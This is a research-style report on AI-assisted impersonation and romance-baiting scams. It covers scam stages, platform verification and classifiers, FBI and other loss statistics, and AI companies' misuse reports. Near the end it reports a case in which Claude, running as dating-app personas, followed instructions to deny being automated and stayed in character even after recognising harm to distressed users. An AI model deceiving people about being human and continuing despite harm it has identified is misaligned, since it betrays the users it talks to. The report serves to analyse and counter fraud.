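# AI-driven impersonation scams and the limits of platform verification

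## How impersonation scams work and what platforms can check

In an impersonation scam, the scammer poses as someone else, such as a bank, a tax office, a film star or an invented lover. Such scams are far older than the internet. *Fake it till you make it* (Asyalı, Frank and Hölzmer, 2026), a study of 26 manuals that guide scam operators, traces their online forms as background. Advance-fee fraudsters, such as the Nigerian "419" emailers, sent mass emails with stock appeals to urgency or sudden wealth and hardly tried to build rapport. Romance scammers groomed their victims patiently and asked for money late. Investment scammers borrowed the vocabulary of professional finance. Romance-baiting scammers combine romance and investment scams, chatting with the victim for weeks or months as a friend or partner before steering them into a fake investment. Romance baiting began in China in the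 early 2010s and spread to Western countries after 2018.

Much of the messaging comes from scam compounds, which are guarded sites, often in Southeast Asia, where workers run scams in shifts. Many of these workers are trafficked. The conversations take place on social networks, dating apps and messaging services, so much of the work of stopping scams falls to these platforms. Platforms and others involved can make four kinds of checks. Identity verification tests whether an account holder or advertiser is the person or firm they claim to be. A content check covers the words, pictures and links. An origin check concerns where a message, image, call or video came from, and verifiable information about this is called its provenance. A money check concerns who receives the payment. Which checks help depends on what the scammer is lying about.

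### Three kinds of impersonation

Some scammers pose as a real person or institution. *Anansi* (2026), a study of job scams that arrive by message, describes fake recruiters who claim to have found the target's résumé on a site such as Indeed or LinkedIn. They promise $250 to $500 a day for a little remote work, sometimes produce fabricated business licences, and send the target to websites that mimic those of legitimate businesses. Other scammers take over a real person's account. Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026) describes a fake talent contest that asks people to vote by entering a phone number and then a code. Entering the code links their WhatsApp account to the scammer's device.

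When a scammer copies a real person or firm, a platform can compare the copy with the original. Meta does this for celebrities and brands, using AI systems that look for misleading profile text and links to look-alike websites. This comparison can't detect a hijacked account, because the account is the original, so the platform has to rely on behaviour, such as a linking request from an unexpected place.

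When a scammer invents a person, there is no genuine profile to compare with the fake one. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) includes an interview with a trafficking survivor whose persona was a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, a trade that most men would ask few questions about. The photographs may belong to a real stranger, and an image search sometimes finds them, but otherwise the platform must check who holds the account. Scammers prepare for that check, often by setting up their profiles with identity documents bought for $70 to $100.

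The third possibility is an AI that poses as a human. A large language model (LLM), an AI system that is trained on text and can write, translate and hold a conversation, can keep up a friendly chat for days. Gressel and colleagues had one do this over WhatsApp with volunteers who believed it was a person. The name and city may also be false, but the new lie is that a human is typing. An identity document does not expose this lie, because a real, verified account holder can let an LLM write every message. To detect it, a platform would need to know whether a person or an LLM wrote the messages, and ordinary text contains hardly any trace of its origin.

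A single scam can combine several forms of deception. For example, an LLM may write messages as an invented woman who recommends a counterfeit of a real trading site. Checking the website would not show that the woman is invented.

### A romance-baiting scam from first message to last payment

Researchers divide the scam into three stages, with roughly the same boundaries but different names. Gressel and colleagues call them Hook, Line and Sinker. Asyalı and colleagues use the scammers' own metaphors of hunting, raising and killing. *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark of scam conversations of many types, uses Initial Contact, Engagement and Termination. This report uses first contact, trust-building and extraction.

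An impersonation scam can begin with a text that seems to have been sent to the wrong number. Suppose Martin, a widowed dentist, receives this message: "Hi Paula, is the vet still on for Thursday?" When he points out the mistake, the sender apologizes, says her assistant mixed up her contacts, and introduces herself as Lin. She then asks whether it is as cold where he is. *Hello, is this Anna?* (Oak and Shafiq, 2025) describes openers like this one, based on accounts from 26 victims. Scammers also approach people on dating apps. Over the first few conversations, the operator collects the target's age, job, city, family background, daily routine and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or stay suspicious, and encourages the promising ones to move to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy.

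**Trust-building.** This stage lasts for weeks or months. The operator writes every day, takes up the target's interests and shares an invented past. Six weeks in, Lin asks how Martin's daughter did in her exam. He says she passed, and that nobody else thought to ask. "Of course I remembered," she writes. "I was nervous all morning. My uncle says I only get like this about gold prices." A moderator would find nothing to object to in this exchange, but the mention of the uncle prepares for a later stage of the scam. Scammers at this stage typically claim a financial background for themselves or a relative, according to Asyalı and colleagues, and often test the victim's compliance with a small request, such as a gift, before they go further.

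In the extraction stage, Lin mentions that she made $400 on a tip from her uncle and offers to show Martin how. "Put in only what you'd spend on a nice dinner," she writes. He deposits $200 on the site she recommends, watches it grow to $260, and successfully withdraws it. Three months later he tries to withdraw $90,000, and the site's help desk tells him to pay a 15 percent tax first. "I had to pay it too," Lin writes. "Borrow it if you must, it's only for two days."

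The scammers control every number on that site. One compound worker told Gressel and colleagues that a replica trading platform, including its source code, sells for a little over $200 on the Chinese marketplace Taobao. The early withdrawal is often real, because a small payout helps win the victim's trust. Some operators then invent fees and account freezes until the victim has nothing left, while others edit the site to display a crash as an excuse to keep the money. People posing as police officers may later approach the victim and offer to recover the money for a fee, so a fraud that began with an invented person can also involve impersonating a real institution.

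### The dispute over the name

This fraud is commonly called "pig butchering", from the Chinese *sha zhu pan*. Scammers coined the term, which likens the victim to a pig that they fatten with affection and then slaughter. Whittaker, Lazarus and Corcoran (2024) object to it in *Are fraud victims nothing more than animals?*, drawing on social psychology. They argue that people find it hard to mistreat someone they regard as fully human, so offenders use dehumanising labels, which ease their guilt. When journalists and police forces repeat the term uncritically, they pass on the offenders' contempt, and the victims suffer a second time. INTERPOL (2024) added that the name shames victims and so deters them from seeking help and giving information to the authorities. It proposed "romance baiting" instead, which focuses on what the offender does.

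The practical claim is plausible, but INTERPOL's announcement gave no figures for it, and Whittaker and colleagues' paper is theoretical. The replacement term is also inaccurate for many of these scams, because the scammers now often pose as friends, mentors or business associates and no romance takes place. Researchers have also tried "cryptocurrency investment fraud" and "hybrid investment fraud", but Asyalı and colleagues found that no alternative was used consistently. The rest of this report uses "romance-baiting scam", including for cases in which the bond is a friendship.

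### What LLMs, cloned voices and swapped faces add

LLMs improve scammers' writing in any language. Workers in scam compounds already use them to polish drafts, translate, and compose replies from the chat history. This removes an old warning sign for victims, such as clumsy English from someone who claims to have grown up in Boston. It also weakens a platform defence. Software can easily match a script pasted into a thousand chats, but an LLM can word each copy differently at almost no cost. LLMs also let one worker keep more conversations going, since the slow part of the work is composing replies that fit what the victim said last week.

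Voice cloning is most useful to scammers who impersonate real people. The software takes a short recording of someone's speech and produces new speech in that voice, either from typed text or by converting what the scammer says into a microphone. Scammers can easily get a recording of anyone who has posted a video of themselves speaking. Familiar examples are calls that seem to come from a relative in trouble or a company director who needs an urgent transfer. In a romance-baiting scam there is no real voice to imitate, so cloning helps less, but it lets several operators on different shifts sound like the same invented woman and lets a man play her on the phone.

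Face-swapping lets scammers pass a video call, which cautious people were told to insist on as a test. The software tracks the operator's face through the camera and draws another face over it in each frame, matching its expression and angle. Scam operations previously used real people to get round the test, and Whittaker and colleagues cite reports that compounds forced trafficked women to act as models in video chats. Software is easier to supply than a model who matches the persona, and insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed described brief "verification" calls with a swapped face as routine. The calls are presumably short because the illusion is more likely to fail the longer they last.

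### Where a scam touches a platform

An impersonation scam passes through several companies, and each sees only part of it. *Understanding Scam Trends and Rail Paths from Reddit Self-Disclosure Narratives* (2026) traces the routes that scams took across platforms, communication channels and payment systems, based on accounts people posted on Reddit. As the scams went on, the routes narrowed, and messaging and payment channels became more prominent. Investment scams depended on platforms more than most other types did.

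When someone creates an account, the platform can check who they are and where the sign-up comes from. Few services demand a passport. Most ask for a phone number or an email address, then check whether one device or network is opening accounts in bulk. WhatsApp (2019) described automated detection that runs at registration, while the account sends messages, and when other users block or report it. Scammers can pass an identity check with a bought identity, and they may leave an account idle for a while so that it looks established.

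Platforms can check more at the advertising stage than at any other stage of a scam. The platform has a paying customer to identify, and it can inspect the advertisement's text, images and linked website before anyone sees them. Meta requires some advertisers to verify their identity, depending on where their advertisements run, their record and how prone the type of advertisement is to abuse. Scams that begin with a wrong-number text skip this stage.

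The wording of a scammer's first message is usually innocent, so the useful signals are how many strangers the account has written to, how few of them answer, and whether the two people know anyone in common. In March 2026 Meta was testing a Facebook alert for friend requests from accounts that had few mutual friends with the user or listed a different country in their profile. Many honest people also fit that description, which is why the response is a warning rather than a ban.

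*The move to an encrypted app.* End-to-end encryption scrambles a message on the sender's device and unscrambles it only on the recipient's. Not even Meta can see or listen to what people send, according to its *Key Transparency Comes to Messenger* (2025). When a scammer and victim move from a dating app to an encrypted service, the dating app can no longer see their conversation and the new service cannot read it. Three sources of information remain. First, the service can still see how the account behaves. Second, users can share messages themselves. Reporting a WhatsApp chat forwards its last five messages, according to Beebom's *WhatsApp Clarifies Spam User Reports Do Not Undermine End-to-End Encryption*, and Messenger offers to review recent messages when a chat with a new contact resembles a common scam. Third, and most recently, the user's own phone can check for scams. In August,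 Meta (2026) announced Scam Alert for WhatsApp, initially in a limited test release, which warns the user of a likely scam without sending message content off the device for this check. The feature is optional and has to be switched on, and a victim in love may not believe the warning.

The platform where the scammer and victim met generally doesn't see the payment. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange does, and it can check whether the recipient's account or wallet is linked to earlier frauds and whether the amount is unusual for the sender. Identity checks on the sender don't help, because the sender is the genuine customer, who orders the transfer willingly and may have a rehearsed answer for a clerk who asks about it. The bank has perhaps a few minutes to intervene, after the scammer has spent months preparing the victim.

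### How a classifier decides

There are billions of messages, too many for people to read, so most of these checks rely on a classifier, a program that scores how likely a message, account or advertisement is to be a scam. Developers train it on past items that reviewers have labelled as scams or as legitimate. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers until the scams score high and the rest score low, and the program then scores new items. It may use wording, images, links, the age of the account, or how many strangers the account has contacted.

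The score does nothing until somebody chooses a threshold, the score above which the platform acts. Two measures describe the result. The detection rate is the share of real scams that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate items that it wrongly flags. Take an invented platform on which 100,000 legitimate first messages and 100 scam messages arrive in a day, and try a strict and a loose threshold:

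| Threshold | Scams flagged (of 100) | Detection rate | Legitimate messages flagged (of 100,000) | False positive rate | Share of flags that are scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 60% | 100 | 0.1% | 37.5% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 90% | 2,000 | 2% | 4.3% |

The looser threshold catches 30 more scams but makes 1,900 more mistakes. Because scams are rare among messages, a false positive rate of 2 percent means that about 96 of every 100 flags fall on innocent people. A platform that bans accounts will want the stricter threshold, and WhatsApp wrote in its white paper that it bans an account when it is confident of abuse. The looser threshold can work for a platform that only shows warnings, unless there are so many that users learn to ignore them.

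Published detection rates are easy to misread. A classifier may flag 90 percent of scam messages in a test and still be of little use if the flags come after the victim has paid. It also matters whether the rate refers to messages, whole conversations or accounts, since one flag among 500 messages can be enough to close a scammer's account. Platforms seldom know what share of all real scams they detect, because many victims tell no one. Laboratory tests avoid this problem by using a collection in which the scams are already identified, but they measure detection only of past scams.

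When a classifier starts to catch a phrase, scammers change the wording, the channel or the accounts, and the detection rate falls even though the classifier is the same. This is called adversarial adaptation. Sometimes scammers move to another platform or country, which is called displacement. Displacement can improve one company's figures without reducing the total number of victims.

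## Complaint and loss statistics

Nobody counts the victims of impersonation scams directly, so official figures rely on the people who come forward. In the United States, many of them complain to the Internet Crime Complaint Center, which the FBI runs. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), released in April, was the first to count complaints that involve AI. In 2025 the centre received 1,008,597 complaints with losses of $20.877 billion, 26 percent more than the year before. Of these, 22,364 complaints (about 2 percent) were labelled "AI Related", with losses of $893 million (about 4 percent of the total).

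The average loss was about $39,900 in AI-related complaints and $20,700 in all complaints. About two-thirds of this gap exists because investment fraud makes up 19.5 percent of AI-related complaints but only 7.2 percent of all complaints. Investment fraud costs victims about $118,500 per complaint, far more than most other types of fraud. Without it, the averages are close, at about $14,500 for AI-related complaints and $13,100 for all complaints.

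The AI share also varies widely between types of fraud:

| Type of fraud | All complaints | AI-related complaints | AI share of complaints | AI share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Employment | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Confidence/romance | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Tech/customer support | 47,794 | 574 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | 260 | 0.8% | 0.9% |
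| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

Each complaint gets only one type, so a romance-baiting scam may appear under investment or romance. About $632 million of the $8.6 billion in investment losses was AI-related.

Government impersonation grew faster than any other large category. Complaints rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses from $406 million to $798 million. Only 260 of the complainants mentioned AI, although cloned voices and fluent official letters would be useful in this kind of fraud. Either AI had little to do with the rise or the victims did not notice it, and the complaint data are not enough to determine which.

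### What the AI label counts

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related when it mentions artificial intelligence, so the victim must notice the AI and think it worth mentioning. Many victims do not notice the fraud while it is going on. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents contact people who appear to be paying into fake cryptocurrency investments. They reached 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78 percent did not know they were being scammed. Some will have realised later that a face or voice was fake, but a chat written by an LLM looks much like any other chat.

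The definition can also include too many complaints. A complaint about losing money on a website that advertised an "AI trading bot" refers to AI even if people typed every message and no bot existed. The label also covers 1,764 complaints about extortion and 763 about harassment or stalking, many of which may not involve an impersonation scam.

The FBI compares the $632 million with the $8.6 billion and concludes that many victims do not realise how much AI may be involved. That may well be true, but the gap would look the same if most investment scammers did not use AI.

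Even a perfect count of scams that involve AI would not measure the losses that AI causes. Suppose a worker in a scam compound uses an LLM to translate his messages to a victim, but his own English is good enough that the victim would have paid anyway. The LLM has added nothing to the loss. If the same worker writes every message in another chat himself, but has time for it only because the LLM is handling his other conversations, then AI has helped cause a loss in a chat that contains no AI text.

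Large losses distort the figures further. A person who has lost $300,000 has more reason than one who has lost $300 to file a complaint and to describe the scam in detail, including any suspicion of AI. AI-related complaints could then show higher average losses even if AI made no difference. Large losses also affect the trend in total losses. An official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, told Congress that reported fraud losses had risen by nearly 430 percent since 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. She attributed the rise largely to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

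There is no AI count from before 2025, so the count cannot show a trend yet. Total losses reported to the FBI rose by 64 percent in 2021 and 49 percent in 2022, before ChatGPT made LLMs widely available at the end of November 2022. They then rose by 21 percent in 2023, 33 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025. The pandemic and the cryptocurrency boom probably inflated the earlier growth, so AI may still have contributed to the later increases, but the rising total is weak evidence that it did.

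### From $21 billion to $148 billion

Most victims never file a complaint, so true losses must be higher than reported ones. The best-known estimate of true losses is in the Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026), which in its July update put American losses for 2025 at $148.2 billion. A government survey found that about 14 percent of fraud victims told the police, so the estimate multiplies the $20.877 billion in reported losses by about 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14).

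The Consumer Federation of America openly applies the 14 percent to dollars, although it is the share of victims who went to the police. In the original March edition, the federation acknowledged that people with larger losses may be more likely to report, but argued that no national estimate reliably measured the difference. The survey it relies on does contain such an estimate. In *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, Morgan (2021) found that victims who went to the police had lost $3,440 on average, and the others $700. The first group accounted for $1.46 billion of the $3.25 billion total, or about 45 percent. Dividing reported losses by that share gives a multiplier of 2.2 and a 2025 total of about $47 billion.

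The lower figure has problems too. Fewer people may file a complaint with the FBI than report to local police, which would raise the multiplier. The survey also provides little information on investment fraud, which now accounts for 41 percent of the losses in the FBI's data. It found ten or fewer such victims among 51,200 respondents, or so few that Morgan marked the estimate as unreliable. Romance-baiting scams had hardly reached Western countries when the interviews took place. Still, the same survey yields a much lower number than the federation's estimate, which undercuts the federation's description of that estimate as a floor.

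The method can also be tried on 2017, the year of the survey. The FBI received reports of just over $1.4 billion in losses that year, according to American Security Today (2018). Multiplying by 7.1 gives about $10 billion, three times the survey's total. Some of the gap is to be expected, because the FBI's figure includes businesses and the survey capped the largest losses to protect respondents' privacy.

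The Consumer Federation of America supports its figure by citing other surveys, including one by IPX1031, a property-exchange company, that implies losses of $128 billion. The similar totals are weak support, because IPX1031 found that 30 percent of adults had been victims within a year, while Morgan found 1.25 percent. Surveys that differ this much on who counts as a victim can reach similar totals by chance. The FTC instead publishes a range. Older Americans reported $2.4 billion in fraud losses in 2024, and the agency estimated their real losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to Fox 13 News' *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*.

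Multiplying the reported losses is even less informative about AI. The federation multiplies the $893 million by the same 7.1 to get $6.3 billion, which assumes that people who never filed a complaint met AI, noticed it and would have mentioned it exactly as often as people who did file. The share attributed to AI stays at about 4 percent because the same multiplier applies to both AI losses and total losses. The federation's press release, *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), says that AI-enabled fraud "added another" $6.3 billion, although that sum is already part of the $148.2 billion.

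### The $75 billion in cryptocurrency

Another approach is to trace payments. Cryptocurrency transfers go into a public ledger, the blockchain, which lists the sending and receiving addresses but not their owners' names. In *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, Griffin and Mei (2024) started with addresses that victims of romance-baiting scams had used. They followed the funds through chains of transfers and currency swaps, and traced $75.3 billion to accounts at large exchanges, where the owners could cash out.

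A *Time* article presented this total as the amount that scammers had stolen. DSHR's Blog (2024) pointed out that the paper instead claims that the networks moved at least that much into suspicious accounts at exchanges. The total counts some money twice, because a network that moves funds from one exchange to another makes a second deposit. Taylor Monahan, a blockchain investigator, suspected that the researchers had also misread some addresses, such as those of brokers and a decentralised exchange, and that the total was too high by "a few orders of magnitude", according to Protos' *Blockchain forensics expert has doubts over $75B 'pig butchering' report*. Misread addresses are a serious risk with this method, because one busy broker can add large sums that have nothing to do with scams.

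Her estimate of the error is too large, though, because a thousandth of $75 billion is $75 million, and victims reported $4.6 billion in investment losses to the FBI in 2023 alone.

The money that left exchanges popular with Western customers is a better guide to Western victims' losses, because it is near the start of the chain of transfers. Fortune (2024) reported that $15 billion of the total came from five such exchanges. In another version of the paper, Griffin and Mei estimated the flow at $27.8 billion a year between 2021 and 2023, including $5.6 billion a year from Western exchanges. The $5.6 billion covers Europeans as well as Americans, and is not far above what Americans reported to the FBI. Losses could be larger, because the tracing misses any network that never touched a known address.

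A ledger entry contains nothing about who or what wrote the messages, so none of these figures bears on AI.

### Britain and Singapore

In Morgan's survey, 31 percent of victims had reported the fraud to their bank or another payment provider, more than twice the share who had told the police. British figures come from the banks. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) separates unauthorised fraud, such as the use of a stolen card, from authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim makes the transfer. Nearly every scam discussed here is of the second kind. Payment Expert (2026) reported that in 2025 unauthorised losses fell by 5 percent to £703.4 million, while authorised losses rose by 19 percent to £576.4 million. Losses to investment scams rose by 40 percent to a record £221.5 million, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* (2026).

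Police in Singapore recorded 37,308 scam cases in 2025, down 27.6 percent, and losses of S$913.1 million, down 17.9 percent, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. Losses fell again in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million from S$500.2 million a year earlier, Bernama reported in *Singapore Scam, Cybercrime Cases Fall 17.9 Pct In H1* (2026). The police credit their own measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta.

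Some Singaporean figures worsened in 2025. The median loss per case rose from S$1,389 to S$1,644, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Scams and Cybercrime Fell by Almost a Quarter in 2025* (2026). Cases in which scammers posed as government officials rose by 123.6 percent, according to The Online Citizen's *Scam cases in Singapore fall 27.6 per cent in first recorded decrease* (2026), an even steeper increase than in the United States. The average loss was about S$24,500, roughly fifteen times the median, so a few very large cases can greatly change the national total.

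Scammers targeting Singapore and Britain can use the same LLMs and face-swapping software, yet losses in the two countries moved in opposite directions. Within a year, other factors can outweigh whatever AI adds to losses.

### Data that would isolate AI's contribution

A scam operation's takings depend on how many people it approaches, what share of them pay, and how much each one pays. AI could change any of these. Suppose an operation approaches 100,000 people, and 20 of them pay an average of $50,000, for a total of $1 million. With an LLM, it approaches 300,000 people, and 30 of them pay an average of $40,000, for a total of $1.2 million. AI has added $200,000, even though a smaller share of people pay and the average victim loses less. In a complaints database, this would appear as a few more victims with smaller losses. To measure the three factors separately, researchers would need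 the number of approaches, which platforms can partly estimate, as Meta has done internally.

The most direct evidence of whether LLMs increase scammers' takings would come from the operations' own records. A scam compound's computers may hold the chats, the payments and the dates on which each team began to use an LLM. If teams started at different times, researchers could compare changes in takings between teams that had the tool and teams that did not yet have it. They would have to check that managers had not given it to their best teams first.

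Without such records, one possible approach is to compare losses by victims' language. Scam workers who grew up speaking Chinese need no help writing to Chinese speakers but may need a great deal to write to Finns. If LLMs contribute to losses, those losses should have risen faster since 2022 among speakers of languages that few scam workers know. Testing this would require complaint data by victim's language and reasonably stable reporting habits within each language group.

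Better complaint forms would help count scams that use cloned voices and swapped faces. The FBI could ask every complainant whether there was a call or a video, collect any recordings, and have specialists examine a random sample, so that the count no longer depended on what victims noticed. This would do little to help count scams that use AI-written text. Repeating the 2017 survey would help explain the totals by showing whether more people are losing money or more of them are reporting it. In July 2026 the Consumer Federation of America still described that survey as the most recent nationally representative measure of how often victims report fraud.

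## Testimony from scam workers and misuse reports from AI companies

Scam workers know details that victims cannot report, such as which software wrote the messages. AI companies know some of these details too, because they can read what scammers typed into their models. Workers and companies describe scammers' daily use of AI in much the same way, but it is harder to learn from either how often an LLM carries on a conversation without a worker involved.

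### Interviews with insiders

Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and 5 victims between 2022 and 2025. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors. The other 30 were more senior or specialised, and included team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found the insiders through charities, survivor networks and their own field contacts, and the victims through a Chinese support group. They interviewed only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. For safety, they took notes during and just after each interview instead of recording it.

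The researchers then sorted the notes by theme. Two of them independently coded the same subset of interviews and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 meaning no more than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If two coders would agree on half of the passages by chance, a kappa of 0.82 means they agreed on 91 percent. Their agreement shows that they applied the themes consistently, but not that the interviewees were right about the operations.

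The study's staffing figure comes from one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff. The researchers reconstructed its structure from insiders' accounts, floor plans drawn by trafficking victims, and staffing data that its personnel department confirmed. About 260 people, or 87 percent of the staff, worked on first contact and trust-building. The other 40 or so managed the division, ran its technology, extracted money from victims and laundered it. The paper's abstract applies the 87 percent to scam labour in general, which data from one division can't support. The split between these roles seems to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic hand-offs to higher-ranking staff.

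Gressel and colleagues conclude that LLMs could readily take over the work of the 87 percent of scam workers who chat for a living, because it is repetitive, scripted and text-based. That figure doesn't measure whether an LLM would do the job as well, which the researchers examined in a week-long experiment on trust.

From late 2024 they also asked insiders about AI. All 34 people they interviewed in this period reported daily use of ChatGPT in their operations, and 30 mentioned reaching it through a VPN, which hides a user's location. Managers had told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. The workers copied and pasted between their chats with targets and ChatGPT to polish, translate and draft replies. ChatGPT could rewrite a rough draft to sound like an upper-class professional, and it let workers write to targets in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese,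 French and Italian. One worker who spoke no English preferred it to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones.

Fewer than 35 percent of the 34 described anything closer to automation. Some operations had an LLM write a different "wrong number" greeting for each target, or shared prompts that had worked well. Others were testing whether one worker could use an LLM to answer several victims at once.

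Insiders also described using face-swapping software on video calls. One all-male team posed as soldiers and made its calls from a particular laptop with the software, so that several men could play the same persona to different targets. A Vietnamese worker used a similar laptop to pass as Chinese or Japanese. These first-hand accounts do not establish how often the targets believed what they saw.

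No insider reported an LLM handling the whole trust-building stage, or an entire scam, by itself. Insiders said the main barrier was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for an API, which lets software send requests to a model. Gressel and colleagues nevertheless expect full automation. They saw more automation of first contact and early trust-building during the last year of interviews, though they do not count the operations involved.

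The interviews are strong evidence that ChatGPT was in wide use. If the 34 interviewees had been a random sample of scam workers, one could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 8 percent of all workers were in operations without it. The sample was not random, and some interviewees may have come from the same compounds, but a unanimous answer is still hard to explain if use was rare. The interviews are weaker evidence about automation, because a trafficked worker knows mainly about their own work, and an operation that had replaced its chat workers with LLMs would have left few survivors to interview.

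### Workers who paste messages into an LLM

The reports that AI companies publish when they ban scammers mostly describe the same copying and pasting. OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) covers a network, apparently in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT to write comments to post under strangers' social media posts, often about golf. The comments were aimed at men over 40, many of them in medical jobs. More often, the network used ChatGPT to translate its chats from Chinese into Japanese or English, and the targets' replies back into Chinese. Workers sometimes supplied a persona's name, job, hobbies and sideline in online investment, and asked for a reply in the voice of a flirty young woman. Many attempts failed, and some ended with the target calling it a scam.

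Translation is the main use of LLMs in other cases too. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) describes workers who translated between Urdu and English to offer fake jobs writing reviews, where victims had to pay before they could collect their earnings. In OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025), the languages included Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. That network offered more than $5 for a single TikTok "like", although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes. The network's first follow-up messages on WhatsApp and Telegram apparently did not come from OpenAI's models. The same texts would suit any recipient, so an LLM had little to add.

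An LLM can also help scammers fake a group conversation. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes a Cambodian group that texted people invitations to WhatsApp groups about investment. Newcomers saw half a dozen accounts chatting, one posing as the expert and the rest as investors with varying degrees of confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation in Chinese and translated it in a single block.

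Scammers also used the models for office work. A scam centre in Myanmar used ChatGPT to draft announcements, allocate desks and dormitory beds, and manage its accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network around the Cambodian city of Poipet that kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Its members also discussed apparent detention and escape attempts. These records support what the trafficking survivors said, and the people who wrote them did not know that anyone would read them.

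The Poipet network ran romance, investment, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and used ChatGPT to create personas and forge passports and legal notices. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "False Witness", a Cambodian operation that targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The scammers invented at least six law firms, impersonated real lawyers and the FBI's complaint centre, and made a fake New York bar membership card, but they used ChatGPT most often to translate messages to and from their targets.

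Some scammers buy this help ready-made. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a Telegram bot that offered romance scammers several AI models and advertised Claude, Anthropic's model, as the one with high emotional intelligence. Scammers could use the bot to write compliments to targets or improve profile pictures. It had more than 10,000 monthly users, not counting the people they contacted.

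### Chatbots that hold the conversation

In a second OpenAI case from February 2026, "Date Bait", a chatbot handled part of the conversation. The Cambodian network behind it ran social media advertisements for "Klub Romantis", a supposed high-end dating and escort service, targeting Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and relationship he wanted and sent him to Telegram. There, human operators using ChatGPT worked alongside automated software. A "mentor" then pressed him to complete a series of paid tasks, such as buying a VIP card or paying a hotel deposit. ChatGPT also produced daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the scammers' estimate of what they could take in a final payment.

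Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the most automated case. An app studio in China built more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas running on Claude sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, or nearly 170,000 messages a day. Sending that many by hand would have taken about 230 workers a day, each sending one message a minute for a twelve-hour shift.

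The studio's instructions told the personas never to admit they were automated, to deflect requests for photos and video calls, and to lead each user through a fixed sequence of conversational stages. Other software invented likes and profile visitors, and tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. The studio also paid real people to appear among the matches, about one for every three AI personas. These workers took live video calls and followed users on social media. When they chatted by text, a smaller model from another company suggested three replies, and they tapped one.

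In the dating apps, software did most of the chatting and people supplied the faces, whereas workers in the compounds do the chatting and use software to supply a face.

Claude stayed in character in effectively all of the exchanges Anthropic sampled. Its instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few exchanges, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

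| Case | What the AI did | People reached | How the company found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf comments and romance baiting (OpenAI, February 2025) | Translated chats, wrote comments and persona replies | Unknown; some chats mention transfers of thousands of dollars | Not stated; Meta found related activity |
| "Wrong Number" (OpenAI, June 2025) | Translated chats, wrote job offers | Unknown; some people demanded refunds | A scam text reached an OpenAI investigator |
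| Staged WhatsApp groups (OpenAI, October 2025) | Wrote cold texts, translated invented conversations | Unknown | A scam text reached an OpenAI investigator |
| Telegram bot (Anthropic, August 2025) | Wrote replies for scammers to send | Unknown; more than 10,000 users of the bot a month | Tip from an independent researcher |
| "Date Bait" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Ran a receptionist chatbot, wrote and translated for staff | Perhaps hundreds at a time | Not stated |
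| "False Witness" (OpenAI, February 2026) | Translated chats, wrote posts, forged documents | Unknown | Not stated; the FBI had warned the public |
| Poipet network (OpenAI, July 2026) | Created personas, translated chats, forged documents | Perhaps hundreds | Tip from WhatsApp |
| Dating apps (Anthropic, September 2026) | Held the conversations | At least 25,000 in two weeks | Not stated |

Only the last row's count of people reached comes from the company's own records. The "hundreds" in the two OpenAI cases come from what the scammers typed, which OpenAI could not verify. Workers may exaggerate to their managers, and a target in a spreadsheet may never have paid.

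### Old playbooks or automated operations

In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that fraudsters were using AI at all stages of their operations. In October, OpenAI wrote that most of the scam activity it had disrupted was about "fitting AI into existing scam playbooks". Both can be true, because a scammer can use AI translation at every stage of an old scam. It is harder to tell whether any operation needs AI to run in its current form.

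People could have done the LLM's work in each of these operations, though more slowly or at greater cost. The Urdu-speaking targets could still have received their job offers through an ordinary translation program. The staged investment groups would have needed a bilingual writer. "Date Bait," whose targeted advertisements OpenAI thought had been a key driver of engagement, would have needed more receptionists.

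The dating-app studio, by contrast, would have lost three-quarters of its profiles and nearly all of its conversations without Claude. AI ran the conversations, but people still designed the apps, wrote the instructions and fixed the order of the conversational stages.

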